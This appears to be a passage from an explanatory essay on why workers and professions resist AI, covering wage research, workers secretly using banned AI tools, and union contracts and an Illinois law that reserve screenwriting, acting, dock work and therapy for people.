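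Lichtenberg suggests that workers may be resisting AI because it lowers their pay. He cites research by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, which found that since 2023 real wages had grown 6.7 points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, with no significant change in employment. That would give workers a financial reason to refuse AI even if nobody lost a job. But neither he nor Angelo reports pay as a reason in either survey. In the Software Finder survey, 45% held back because they feared becoming replaceable.

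Workers also break rules to use AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose employers had banned generative AI. Five of them used it secretly. Some ran it on a personal laptop and said they had to choose between breaking the ban and working more slowly than their colleagues. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show why an employer's records can be wrong in either direction, since workers may secretly use AI that is banned or avoid AI that is required.

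### Contracts and laws that reserve work for people

Workers can also refuse together, through a union or a professional body. Four recent rules protect very different kinds of work:

| Work | Rule | Who sought it | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriting | Union contracts of 2023 and 2026 | Writers Guild of America | Treating AI as a writer, or requiring a writer to use it | A writer using AI with the studio's consent |
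| Acting | Union contract of 2026 | SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | AI performers that don't add "significant additional value" | AI performers that do |
| Dock work on the US East and Gulf coasts | Union contract to 2030 | International Longshoremen's Association | Fully automated terminals | Partly automated machinery, if the two sides agree on staffing |
| Therapy in Illinois | State law of 2025 | Legislators, with support from the state's social workers' association | AI that provides therapy or makes therapeutic decisions | AI for therapists' administrative work |

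Hollywood screenwriters' contract rules limit AI but do not ban it completely. The writers won their first AI rules after a 148-day strike, as Carpenter reports in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*. The 2026 contract keeps those rules and also requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train generative AI, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. These terms mainly protect writers' pay, credit and control over their work. A writer can still ask a chatbot for ideas if the studio agrees.

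The actors' contract comes closer to reserving the work for humans. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), producers may use an AI performer only if it brings significant additional value over a live actor or a digital capture of one, and union leaders say that this and other provisions will keep the use of AI actors minimal. As written, though, the rule is a test of performance. An AI that was as good as an actor and much cheaper would presumably fail it, but one that could do something no actor can might pass. The rule's strictness will depend on how arbitrators interpret "significant".

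The votes on these contracts are weak evidence even of what writers and actors think about AI. The writers approved theirs by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026), but the package also raised minimum pay and rescued their health fund. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that 91.4% of the actors who voted were in favour, on a turnout of 19.3%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes. Some of them may have cared mostly about their pensions. A member could have voted for the contract whether they wanted a total ban on AI actors or didn't mind them.

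Dockworkers' resistance to automation concerns cranes and vehicles and began long before generative AI. Their interests clearly differ from those of customers. Hardly anyone who buys shoes cares whether a person or a machine unloaded the container, and shoppers would benefit slightly from faster or cheaper ports. The union won its terms because it could close the ports, as it did for three days in October 2024.

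A rule can therefore exist even if the public would gain from scrapping it. Suppose AI actors would save 100 million viewers $2 a year each and cost 50,000 actors $3,000 a year each. Viewers would gain $200 million a year in total, and actors would lose $150 million. Many actors would strike to avoid losing $3,000, but few viewers would campaign to save $2. Viewers also wouldn't take part in contract negotiations between actors and studios, so the contract would reflect the actors' losses and the studios' profits but not the viewers' savings.

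The Illinois law is different because elected politicians passed it and because the public has its own objections to automating therapy. The profession and most of the public probably agree here, but therapists also have a financial interest in keeping out a cheap competitor, and either motive would lead them to support the same law. The law also limits the minority who would be content with an AI therapist. Many people choose to talk to general chatbots about personal problems such as a divorce, whatever they think of AI therapists, and a ban is much harder to apply to those conversations than to a company that advertises a digital therapist.

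A union most needs a rule against AI when it expects customers to accept it, so such rules aren't evidence that customers refuse AI. If audiences walked out of every film with an AI actor, studios would have no reason to make one, and actors could use their bargaining power for something else. The same may be true of therapy, since a legislator who thought nobody would confide in a chatbot would have had little reason to pass a law against chatbot therapy. Likewise, the lack of a rule against robot nannies doesn't mean that parents want them.
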